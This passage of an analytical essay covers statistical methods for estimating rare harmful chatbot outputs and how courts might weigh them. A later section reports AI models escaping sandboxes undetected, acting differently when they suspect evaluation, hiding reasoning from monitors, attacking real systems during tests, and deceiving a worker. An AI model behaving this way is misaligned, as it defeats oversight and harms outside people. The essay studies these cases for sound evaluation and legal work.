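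That could help a company decide how often users may retry. It is less useful in a lawsuit, because the guarantee holds for 90% of new prompts as a group, and the claimant's prompt may be among the other 10%. The new prompts must also come from the same source as the prompts used for the correction, and a prompt chosen by a lawyer does not meet that condition.

### The exact probability of one text

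Nobody has to wait for a model to produce a specific text, such as a paragraph from a novel. A tester can feed in the paragraph and read off the probability that the model assigns to each token in turn. Their product is the probability of the whole text:

p = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt and token 1) × …

Calculating the probability of a specific output takes one pass through the model, and the result is exact for the chosen settings, however small it is. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) used this calculation in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* to measure what a model has memorized. They gave models the first 50 tokens of a training text, calculated the probability of the exact next 50, and used the repeated-sampling formula to find how many attempts a user would need. To check the calculations, they drew 1,000 samples for each of 250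 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated probabilities.

The older test for memorisation runs the model once, always taking the most likely token, and checks whether the output contains the text. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, this test failed because the correct token ranked second at step 37 of 50, and the output then diverged from the passage. With ordinary sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the passage, so ten attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. The researchers also tested 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron. The older test extracted 1.3% of them from the model Pythia 2.8B, while sampling without a limit on attempts could extract about 9%.

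The older test can also overstate the risk. A user has to make about 17 attempts at each passage before even 1.3% of the passages have at least a 50% chance of appearing.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied the method to 200 books and 14 models whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of continuing it word for word for 50 tokens. Reaching that threshold takes a typical probability of about 87% for each token. In a novel published after the models' training, no passage apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations reached one in a quadrillion, a probability too small for any sampling experiment to measure. This comparison gives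 an expert good grounds for saying that a passage above 0.1% is not a lucky guess.

Averages were a poor guide to particular books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. About 43% of the first Harry Potter book lay in passages that the model would continue correctly at least half the time, and the researchers extracted a near-perfect copy of the whole book by prompting the model with its first few words. By contrast, less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*, was extractable from any model. This fits the finding in that case that Llama reproduced no more than about 50 words of any of the plaintiffs' books.

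A court could treat a high figure as near-proof that the model has stored the passage, and as the exact probability of extracting it with that prompt. The figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users would get the passage, since few of them type 50 tokens of a novel. Cooper and colleagues accept that copyright law may need a different threshold from their 0.1% if it takes thousands of prompts to get one copy. But the figure can also understate copying, because it excludes a version with even one changed comma. They mention later work in which passages near the threshold often came out almost word for word on the first attempt.

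### Proven minimums for harmful answers

The probability of a harmful answer is harder to estimate than that of a paragraph of Orwell because a harmful answer can take countless forms. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those forms, which nobody can list in full. An incomplete list still gives a minimum, since the missing forms could only add to the total.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, build such a list automatically. Their program treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. It uses patterns in the model's internal activity to follow the branches that seem likely to turn harmful. Once a partial answer is harmful, the program adds that branch's probability to the total and moves to another branch. If the patterns are a poor guide, the program will miss harmful branches, but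 the total will still be a valid minimum.

The minimum probabilities are often tiny. For a question about the best ways to rob a bank, the highest minimum for Llama 3.2 3B was 1.3 in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of just 1,000 tokens found nothing harmful and gave an upper limit of 10%, so the true probability could be anywhere from about one in a million to one in ten. For a question about an explosive, the highest minimum for Phi-4 was 3 in 100 trillion. At that rate, if a billion people a day asked the question, we would expect one harmful answer about every 90 years.

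The estimate also depends on how harm is defined. In most of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. One answer to a question about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi counted because it named a common networking tool, after a warning that hacking is illegal. The mathematics gives a lower bound on how often the terms appear, which is not the same as how often anyone gets dangerous help. The method also assumes that an answer with a harmful beginning stays harmful, whatever follows.

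If harm is sensibly defined, a proven minimum probability would show only that a harmful answer is possible, which most defendants won't dispute. However small the minimum is, it can't establish that the answer is rare. A defendant who quoted "3 in 100 trillion" as the risk would be presenting a minimum as an estimate.

### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

To get an estimate instead of a minimum, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a long-established statistical method for rare events. They drew answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers far more often, then weighted each one by how likely the original was to write it:

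estimated p = average of h(x) × P_original(x) / P_altered(x)

Here *x* is an answer, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the original writes a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the altered copy writes it once in five. Each occurrence in the copy's samples then counts as 0.0001 / 0.2, or 0.0005. A thousand samples from the copy would contain about 200 occurrences, so the estimate of the original's rate would be about 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. A thousand samples from the original would probably contain none.

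The researchers made the altered copy by activation steering. They compared the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then shifted that activity in the unsafe direction while the model was writing. Too strong a shift defeats the purpose, because the copy then writes harmful answers that the original hardly ever would. The researchers therefore added options to blend the two models and to switch back to the original partway through an answer, and they chose the settings using 10% of their 313 requests. With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with the counts from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, though those tests used only 20 prompts each and two models.

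The comparison covers only probabilities that 10,000 ordinary samples can detect, because the researchers left out requests for which those samples included no harmful answers. But they also report an estimate of 5 in a trillion for one question they put to Phi-4. Although importance sampling is right on average over many repetitions, most runs will produce estimates that are too low if the altered copy seldom writes the kind of harmful answer that the original is most likely to give, and the results may not show the error. The same doubt applies to Phi-4's one-in-a-million estimate for the question about xenophobic attitudes, but not to the 19% for the worst paraphrase, which anyone with the model could check with 50 ordinary samples.

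Another program decided which answers were harmful, so false flags can distort these estimates just as they can with log samples.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from physics called transition path sampling. Without changing the model, a program cuts a finished text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps either the new version or the old one, by a rule that favours unusual texts. After thousands of rounds, it has collected texts that the model would almost never write normally. A further calculation combines collections made with weaker and stronger versions of the rule to estimate how common each kind of text would be if unusual texts were not favoured.

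The researchers tested this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and looked for stories too hard for children to read. More than 4 million ordinary samples contained few or none of the most extreme stories. With a similar number of tokens, the new method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could. The errors were still large. Doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates for the rarest stories by nearly 100%, and the researchers think these figures are probably right only to the order of magnitude.

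Some of the "difficult" stories were nonsense, including one about a character whose name ended in "ru" repeated dozens of times. The search had found a flaw in the readability formula, which treats long words as hard words. A search for outputs that a program scores as harmful could likewise turn up harmless ones that the program scores wrongly. The method also works best with a score that rises gradually, as readability does, but an answer often either contains the dangerous instructions or doesn't. An expert could cite this study to show that the approach is feasible, but the study can't yet support an estimate for a commercial chatbot.

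### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a test

Users type millions of different prompts, and a test includes only a few of them. If each of *n* prompts is run once, and they have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from a few prompts that are unusually likely to produce harmful output, and a small test may contain none of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict how likely the worst prompts are to produce such output.

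They first measure the probability of a harmful answer for every prompt in the test, even if it is tiny. They convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests a simple pattern among the highest scores:

log(share of prompts that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

On a graph, this is a straight line, which the researchers fit to the ten highest scores and extend. To predict the worst of 100,000 prompts from a test of 1,000, they find the score at which the line gives a share of one in 100,000, then convert that score back to a probability.

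Most of the tests used Claude models and 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each substance. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to estimate the highest probability of a harmful output from any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of those that went from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of those misses must involve small probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

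The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. For a safety test, overestimating the risk is better than underestimating it. If a claimant relies on such a forecast, the defence is likely to point out that it probably overstates the risk.

These tests also simplified the problem by using the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful information, which takes a single pass to calculate. When the researchers instead sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, or 17 percentage points. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

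Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates. From about 2,300 paraphrased requests, they predicted the worst results among 5,400 others quite well. That is a small increase in scale, and because they split the paraphrases at random, both groups probably contained different wordings of the same request.

All such forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts and that the line stays straight. Jones and colleagues tested whether it does over about three orders of magnitude. A company that tests 1,000 prompts and forecasts for a billion extends the line over six orders of magnitude. Their study did not cover users who change their prompts in response to the model's answers, and those users may well write the worst prompts.

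### What a certificate for conversations covers

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) describe a method for conversations with several turns, which they call certification. For each of 68 harmful goals, such as help with a cyberattack, they collected 100 related questions and drew random sequences of them under four sets of rules. For each goal and set of rules, they held 50 conversations with each of six models, and GPT-4o judged the answers. From the number of harmful conversations, they calculated an exact 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the probability of a harmful conversation.

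The intervals are good at showing that harm is common. For DeepSeek-R1 and cybercrime, the typical interval under one set of rules was 72% to 94%, and 50 conversations are plenty to establish that. They are much worse at showing that harm is rare. With no harmful conversations in 50, the typical result for Amazon's Nova Premier under two sets of rules, the upper limit is

1 − 0.025^(1/50) = 7.1%

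So even the best possible certificate cannot rule out a harm rate as high as one conversation in 14. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3.7 million conversations with no harmful ones.

The intervals also hold only for the kind of conversation that the researchers constructed. For chemical and biological goals, the typical lower limit for DeepSeek-R1 was 55% when some questions came with text designed to defeat the safety training, and 21–23% under the other three sets of rules. None of these figures measures how often harmful outputs occur in deployment. The study produced about 1,600 intervals, and at the 95% level up to about 80 of them could miss the true value. A lawyer who quotes only the most striking interval should have to disclose how many others there were.

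### Who can run these methods

| Method | Result | Main assumption | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Estimate with a confidence interval | Independent samples, fixed settings | Ordinary use |
| Probabilistic extraction (Hayes and colleagues; Cooper and colleagues) | Exact probability of one text | The user supplies the same opening words | Token probabilities |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Proven minimum | A correct definition of harm | Weights |
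| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Estimate with error | The altered copy writes the same kinds of harmful answers | Weights |
| Transition path sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Estimate, roughly to the order of magnitude | Long enough runs and a gradual score | In principle, only the ability to restart an answer midway |
| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Forecast | A straight line and similar future prompts | Token probabilities, or a great deal of sampling |
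| Conversation certificates (Wang and colleagues) | Confidence interval | The constructed conversations are the relevant ones | Ordinary use |

With a closed commercial model, an outsider can rely only on methods that need ordinary use, which are the weakest for rare outputs. The developer can use every method. But an expert who works directly with the weights measures the model without the system prompt and filters that the claimant's service may have had, and those could have made harmful answers much rarer.

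### Would a US judge admit the estimate?

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. Since an amendment in December 2023, it has said explicitly that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors that bear on reliability: whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether there are standards for using it, and whether experts generally accept it. A method doesn't have to satisfy every factor.

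Repeated sampling should pass easily, since the statistics behind it are decades old and the other side can rerun the test if it has the same model. Probabilistic extraction also looks strong, because researchers have checked it against real samples and against books that the models can't have seen, and the calculation leaves little to the expert's discretion. Any dispute would more likely be about relevance. A 40% chance that a model will continue a page of Harry Potter helps to prove that the model has stored the page, but it is little evidence of lost book sales.

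Importance sampling is generally accepted as a statistical method, but a judge must also consider how the expert applied it. An expert could check an estimate of one in 1,000 against ordinary samples and state an error rate, but no such check is possible for an estimate of 5 in a trillion. A confidence interval covers only random sampling error, so it doesn't solve this problem. It leaves out mistakes made by the program that labels answers as harmful, which may be the larger source of error for rare outputs.

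Forecasts are the evidence most open to challenge. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between it and the data is too great. When a test of 1,000 prompts is used to forecast results for 90,000 similar ones, there is a published record of the forecast errors, even if the errors are large. No such record exists for forecasts about a billion prompts from real users, so a judge could reasonably exclude the number while letting the expert describe the test results.

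A proven minimum, by contrast, has an error rate of zero if the definition of harm is right. But "at least 3 in 100 trillion" could easily mislead a jury, and Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if its risk of misleading substantially outweighs its value as evidence. If a method is only shaky, *Daubert* relies on cross-examination and opposing experts to expose the weakness.

A proposed Rule 707 would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the evidence would have to meet those requirements coming from a human witness. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the usual timetable, it can't take effect before December 2027.

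Even if Rule 707 were in force, it would rarely matter for the estimates described here, because a party would almost always need an expert to explain them, and Rule 702 already covers that expert's testimony. Rule 707 would matter if a company submitted an automated safety score, or a program's labels for a million conversations, without a witness who could be questioned about them. A log of the chatbot's answer to the claimant would probably fall outside the rule, because the claimant offers it to show what the chatbot told her, which requires no expert opinion.

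## Which behaviour counts as typical of a model?

An expert can calculate a rate correctly but over the wrong conversations. The same chatbot may have one rate of harmful answers across all its users, a higher rate in long conversations, and another among minors. The rate may also differ between versions or when the safety filter is off. All these rates can be accurate, and a sixteen-year-old claimant who had been chatting for six hours belongs to several of these groups. A rate's reference class is the group of cases used to calculate it, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem.

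In 1876 the logician John Venn pointed out that the chance of a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption living to 61 depends on whether we count him among Englishmen of fifty or among people with consumption. American judges faced the same problem in the case of Charles Shonubi, who was caught smuggling heroin through New York's JFK airport in December 1991. His sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier, undetected trips. The government offered figures for other Nigerian smugglers caught at JFK in the same period. The trial judge used them, but the appeals court wanted evidence specific to Shonubi and sent the case back. Shonubi was also a toll collector, and it isn't obvious why the comparison group should be based on his nationality rather than his job.

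The philosopher James Franklin proposes defining the comparison group by every feature that changes the rate and ignoring the rest. That is rarely possible with people, but it is nearly possible with a language model. Apart from small rounding effects, the probability of an answer depends only on the model version, the settings and the text the model receives, including any system prompt and earlier messages. An expert who has all of these can run the claimant's exact conversation 10,000 times. Those reruns are the best evidence of how likely the answer was in that conversation, but they are much too narrow to show how the product treats its users in general.

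### A rate of 1 in 100,000 that hides 1 in 100

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations in a week, 10,000 of them are long conversations with people in crisis, and all the harmful answers occur among those 10,000.

| Group | Conversations | With a harmful answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in crisis, long conversations | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,990,000 | 0 | 0 |
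| All users | 10,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |

The company can truthfully report a rate of 1 in 100,000, although no group of users faces that risk. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would include about 100 from the group in crisis and would have a 37% chance of containing no harmful answers. Measuring the overall rate with a 25% margin of error would take about 6.1 million randomly chosen conversations. An expert who could pick out the group in advance would need only about 6,100 of its conversations to measure the group's rate with the same margin of error.

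A claimant can also divide the conversations too finely. Suppose the same 100 harmful answers fall at random among the 10 million conversations, and an expert sorts these into 10,000 groups of 1,000 by subject, time of day and region. About 100 of the groups will then contain a harmful answer. Each of those will show a rate of at least 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the average, by chance alone. The expert can avoid this mistake by choosing the group before looking at the results, or by checking the rate again in new conversations. It also helps to have a reason to expect the group to be different.

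### What OpenAI said about long conversations

OpenAI has given such a reason for long conversations. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

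The statement gives no rate and doesn't define "long", but it shows that conversation length is relevant. Since most conversations are short, a rate calculated over all conversations mostly reflects the short ones, where the safeguards work best.

Long conversations would contain more harmful answers even if the safeguards never weakened, because they contain more answers. If every answer has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, a conversation with five answers has about a 0.05% chance of including a harmful one, and a conversation with 500 answers has about a 4.9% chance. If the safeguards do weaken, and the chance per answer rises to 1 in 1,000 after the hundredth answer, the 500-answer conversation has about a 34% chance. Comparing short conversations with long ones can't separate these two effects, so an expert has to compare early answers with late ones.

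Later versions may be better, but reports about them are little help in judging the version somebody used in the spring of 2025. The Decoder reports OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces further changes for cases where the risk emerges gradually.

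Age is harder to use as a reference class. OpenAI's 2025 statement describes extra protections for users the company knows are under 18. A fifteen-year-old who gave a false birth date would presumably get the adult settings but write like a fifteen-year-old. The rate of harmful outputs for known minors could be too low for that user, and the rate for adults could be too high or too low. The closest group would be minors with adult accounts, but the company may not be able to identify them.

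### Three meanings of "typical"

A company may call a harmful answer untypical while the claimant calls it exactly what the model does, even if they agree on all the facts. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer to a certain question once in 10,000 samples, and the rate is stable, meaning that repeated tests under the same conditions give about the same figure.

If "typical" means most frequent, the dangerous answer isn't typical, but hardly any exact text is. Even the most common response in the Thinking Machines experiment made up less than 8% of the total. This definition works only for kinds of answer, so whether an answer counts as typical depends on how the expert groups them. For example, "names a dangerous dose" will be more frequent than "names 50 mg".

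"Typical" can also mean expected in normal use, which depends on how often people ask the question. If a model gives a dangerous answer about once in every 10,000 times it is asked, a person who asks once shouldn't expect that answer, but a company whose users ask 10,000 times a day should expect it about once a day. The answer is then typical of the service but not of any single conversation. If nobody outside a laboratory asks the question, the answer isn't typical of the service either.

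In a third sense, close to Martin Smith's idea of normic support, behaviour is typical if it needs no special explanation. The dangerous answer is typical in this sense, because a 1-in-10,000 result sometimes comes up. An answer that appeared once and then never again in 100,000 reruns would need an explanation. If its true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of no repeats would be about 1 in 22,000, so the original conversation probably differed from the reruns in some way, and someone should look for the difference.

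This third meaning is too broad. A model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so nearly every output could count as typical because nothing had gone wrong. Requiring a stable rate helps, but it leaves open how high the rate has to be. A judge would lose little by asking witnesses to replace the word "typical" with a rate and the group it applies to.

### Habit, character and similar accidents

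Evidence law has long addressed a related question: what a person's other conduct proves about one occasion. In American federal courts, Rule 404 generally bars using evidence of a person's character, such as a reputation for careless driving, to show that the person acted in line with it on a particular occasion. Rule 406 allows evidence of a habit, such as always driving past a particular stop sign without stopping, for the same purpose.

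The official commentary on Rule 406 lists "adequacy of sampling and uniformity of response" as key factors in deciding whether behaviour is a habit. In *Reyes v. Missouri Pacific Railroad* (1979), a train ran over a man lying on the tracks, and the railway offered his four convictions for public drunkenness as evidence that he was drunk at the time. A federal appeals court held that four convictions in three and a half years did not make a habit.

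By this standard, a dangerous answer that appears once in 10,000 samples is far from a habit. If the model has a habit, it is giving the safe answer, and the company would be the party relying on that habit. Even the 60% rate in the case of the silent user would probably not qualify, since we wouldn't call something a person does six times out of ten a habit. Both rules refer to persons, but Rule 406 also covers an organisation's routine practice, and a company could argue that this includes what its chatbot tells customers.

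A model's typical behaviour differs from a person's character in several ways. We infer a person's character from a few past acts in different situations because we can't put the person back in the situation that matters. We can put a model back in that situation, so we don't need to reason from a general trait. A company can also change a model's behaviour overnight with a new version or a new system prompt. And if a pharmacist deliberately named a lethal dose to one customer in 10,000, we would look for a motive, but a model that samples its answers can give such an answer at the same rate without any motive.

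A model may not have a single character. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare models to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. The performance doesn't reveal the actor's own beliefs or predict what they will do offstage. The same model can play a patient tutor under one system prompt and a cruel villain in a game under another, so an expert who reports that "the model" is cruel should have to specify the instructions it was given.

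One reason for the character rule also applies to AI companies, though. Courts worry that jurors who hear about a defendant's past misconduct will punish the defendant for it. Jurors who have read fifty appalling chatbot answers to other people may likewise want to punish the company for all of them, regardless of what happened to the claimant.

Product cases offer a closer analogy than character evidence. American courts let the victim of an accident tell the jury about other accidents if they happened in substantially similar circumstances. How similar they must be depends on what the victim wants to prove with them. In *Four Corners Helicopters v. Turbomeca* (1992), a case about a helicopter engine, a federal appeals court required a high degree of similarity to prove that a product is dangerous, and less to prove that the maker knew of a possible defect.

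For a chatbot, similar circumstances would at least include the model version, filters, conversation length and subject. In the Getty case, the parties likewise treated each version separately. A dangerous answer to a one-line question is weak evidence of what happened to someone 300 messages into a conversation, even if the two answers are identical. But the company may still have learned from it that the model could name a lethal dose.

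The similarity test doesn't account for how much a model is used. Five similar accidents could come from a thousand conversations or from a billion, and a jury that hears only about the five can't tell which. Courts do consider the amount of use when a manufacturer argues that its product has a clean record. In *Forrest v. Beloit* (2005), a case about a paper-making machine, a federal appeals court found that the trial judge should not have admitted testimony about an absence of earlier accidents without better evidence of how many similar machines had operated in similar conditions. It would make sense to require evidence of use from a company that says it has received no complaints about its chatbot.

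### Does a tested model behave like a deployed one?

In late 2026, two news reports about one model gave correct but seemingly contradictory accounts of sandbox escapes, because they relied on different tests. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, described an improvement in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. About three weeks later, 凤凰网 (2026) announced in the headline of a Chinese article, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, that leading models had become clearly better at escaping sandboxes.

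Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. It did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A Chinese article covered tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, instead told models to try to get out and checked whether a monitoring program noticed. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

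AISI's 45% escape rate leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped in about 16% of all runs. AISI had also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

None of these figures is a share of real uses. The 3.1% is a share of situations that Anthropic constructed, so estimating a deployment rate from it would require knowing how often similar situations arise in real use. The figure is more useful for comparing models, since the drop from 39% to 3.1% is large.

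Anthropic has also published a figure much closer to a deployment rate. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 reports certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one output). This figure excludes any such actions that the monitoring failed to detect. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

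Safeguards also matter when choosing a reference class. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. A claimant harmed by Fable can't simply cite a test of Mythos, and Fable's record would be a poor defence in a case about Mythos.

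More troublingly, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. According to the same article, OpenAI found that AI agents write down much less of their reasoning when told they are being monitored.

A model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. Anthropic's audit used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 met this criterion in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic did little to estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

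A rough calculation shows why that matters. If a share *a* of test runs is affected by awareness, the measured rate is a mixture:

measured rate = a × (rate in affected runs) + (1 − a) × (rate in unaffected runs)

In the worst case, a model with a measured misbehaviour rate of 3.1% never misbehaves in affected runs, and all the misbehaviour occurs in the others. If 43% of runs are affected, the rate in the others would then be 3.1 / 57, or 5.4%. If 96% are affected, it would be 3.1 / 4, or about 78%. These percentages come from different tests, so neither result is an estimate for Mythos 5.2. A good test score could be strong evidence of good behaviour or almost none, depending on the share of affected runs in the same test, which nobody has published.

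It would help to know how often models in ordinary use suspect that they are being tested. If they suspected it as often as they do in tests, the tests would be representative in this respect. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined both whether models can tell tests from deployment and whether they tend to do so. Summerfield and colleagues caution that a model able to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations when asked doesn't necessarily apply the distinction to its own situation.

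A model can also behave worse when its reasoning treats the situation as a possible test. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A developer could still argue that its model would have behaved better outside a test, but would need evidence.

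According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The cause could be improved training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Two experts could well have the same disagreement in court, even if they accept all of each other's data.

### Anecdotes and rare acts

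Summerfield and colleagues at AISI argue that much of the evidence for scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, consists of striking anecdotes. They compare it to the evidence from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

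Summerfield and colleagues take their AI example from a well-known story about GPT-4, which supposedly hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Summerfield and colleagues accept the use of such stories, but want researchers to add how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances, and to compare it with a control condition.

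They also want researchers to rule out ordinary mistakes. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, the definition of cheating included unexpected moves that might have been meant to confuse the opponent, but some of those could have been bad moves. A tennis player who calls a good serve out may be cheating or may have misjudged it, and one call isn't enough to tell which.

Jones and colleagues point out that even a single failure can be catastrophic when the stakes are high. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the stakes shouldn't change how anyone assesses the evidence. That seems right about what to believe, but people can reasonably take precautions against something they think unlikely. An airline may inspect its whole fleet after one engine failure without concluding that its engines usually fail.

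A low rate of harmful behaviour can mean little if most of the transcripts counted gave the model no opportunity for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which makes the rate about 1 in 120 million. But those transcripts included all sorts of tests and training runs, most of which offered no opportunity for such access. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet found three of the four incidents. That is a rate of 1 in 47,000, more than 2,500 times as high.

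All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. The narrower group is better for predicting what would happen if somebody made that mistake again. Neither rate describes customers' use of Claude, because the tests ran without the released models' safeguards.

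The AISI incident involved far fewer runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Even with so few runs, the 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36% rules out a one-off accident under those conditions.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tried to reproduce the behaviour in simulated versions of the test, as Summerfield and colleagues recommend. Mythos 5 frequently attacked again, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, so a court that heard only about Mythos 5 could wrongly conclude that the behaviour was unique to that model.

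## When does a low rate of harm make a developer liable?

Knowing that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations does not settle whether its developer is liable for the harm. Neither American nor European law has a general threshold below which a risk is acceptable. A negligence claim depends mainly on whether the developer took reasonable care to prevent the harm, but in a product liability claim, the product may be defective even if the developer was careful.

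### What a precaution costs and what it saves

In January 1944, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. On this approach, skipping a precaution is negligent if

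B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so *P* should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

Suppose one conversation in a million contains a harmful answer, and each harmful answer causes $10,000 of harm on average, with most causing none and a few causing deaths. The expected harm is one cent per conversation. A filter that prevents half of that harm saves half a cent per conversation, so a careful company would use it if it cost 0.2 cents per conversation to run. On a service with a billion conversations a day, the filter would prevent $5 million of harm a day and cost $2 million. The number of conversations multiplies both amounts equally, so it doesn't change whether the filter is worth using, even though "a thousand a day" may sound very different to a jury than "one in a million".

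The number of conversations matters when the cost of a precaution is fixed. Suppose the company could retrain the model once for $3 million, which would halve the harm for a year. On the large service, this would prevent $3 million of harm in less than a day. On a service with a million conversations a day, it would prevent only about $1.8 million of harm over the year. Leaving the same error rate uncorrected could therefore be negligent at a large company but not at a small one. A lawyer can also mislead a court by comparing a total with a per-conversation figure, such as the $3 million cost with the one-cent risk in a single conversation.

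The choice of denominator also matters when the developer can aim a precaution at the people most at risk. Suppose the imaginary service has 10 million conversations a week, and all 100 harmful answers occur in 10,000 long conversations with people in crisis. Human review costs $5 per conversation and prevents half the harm.

| | Review every conversation | Review only the crisis group |
|---|---|---|
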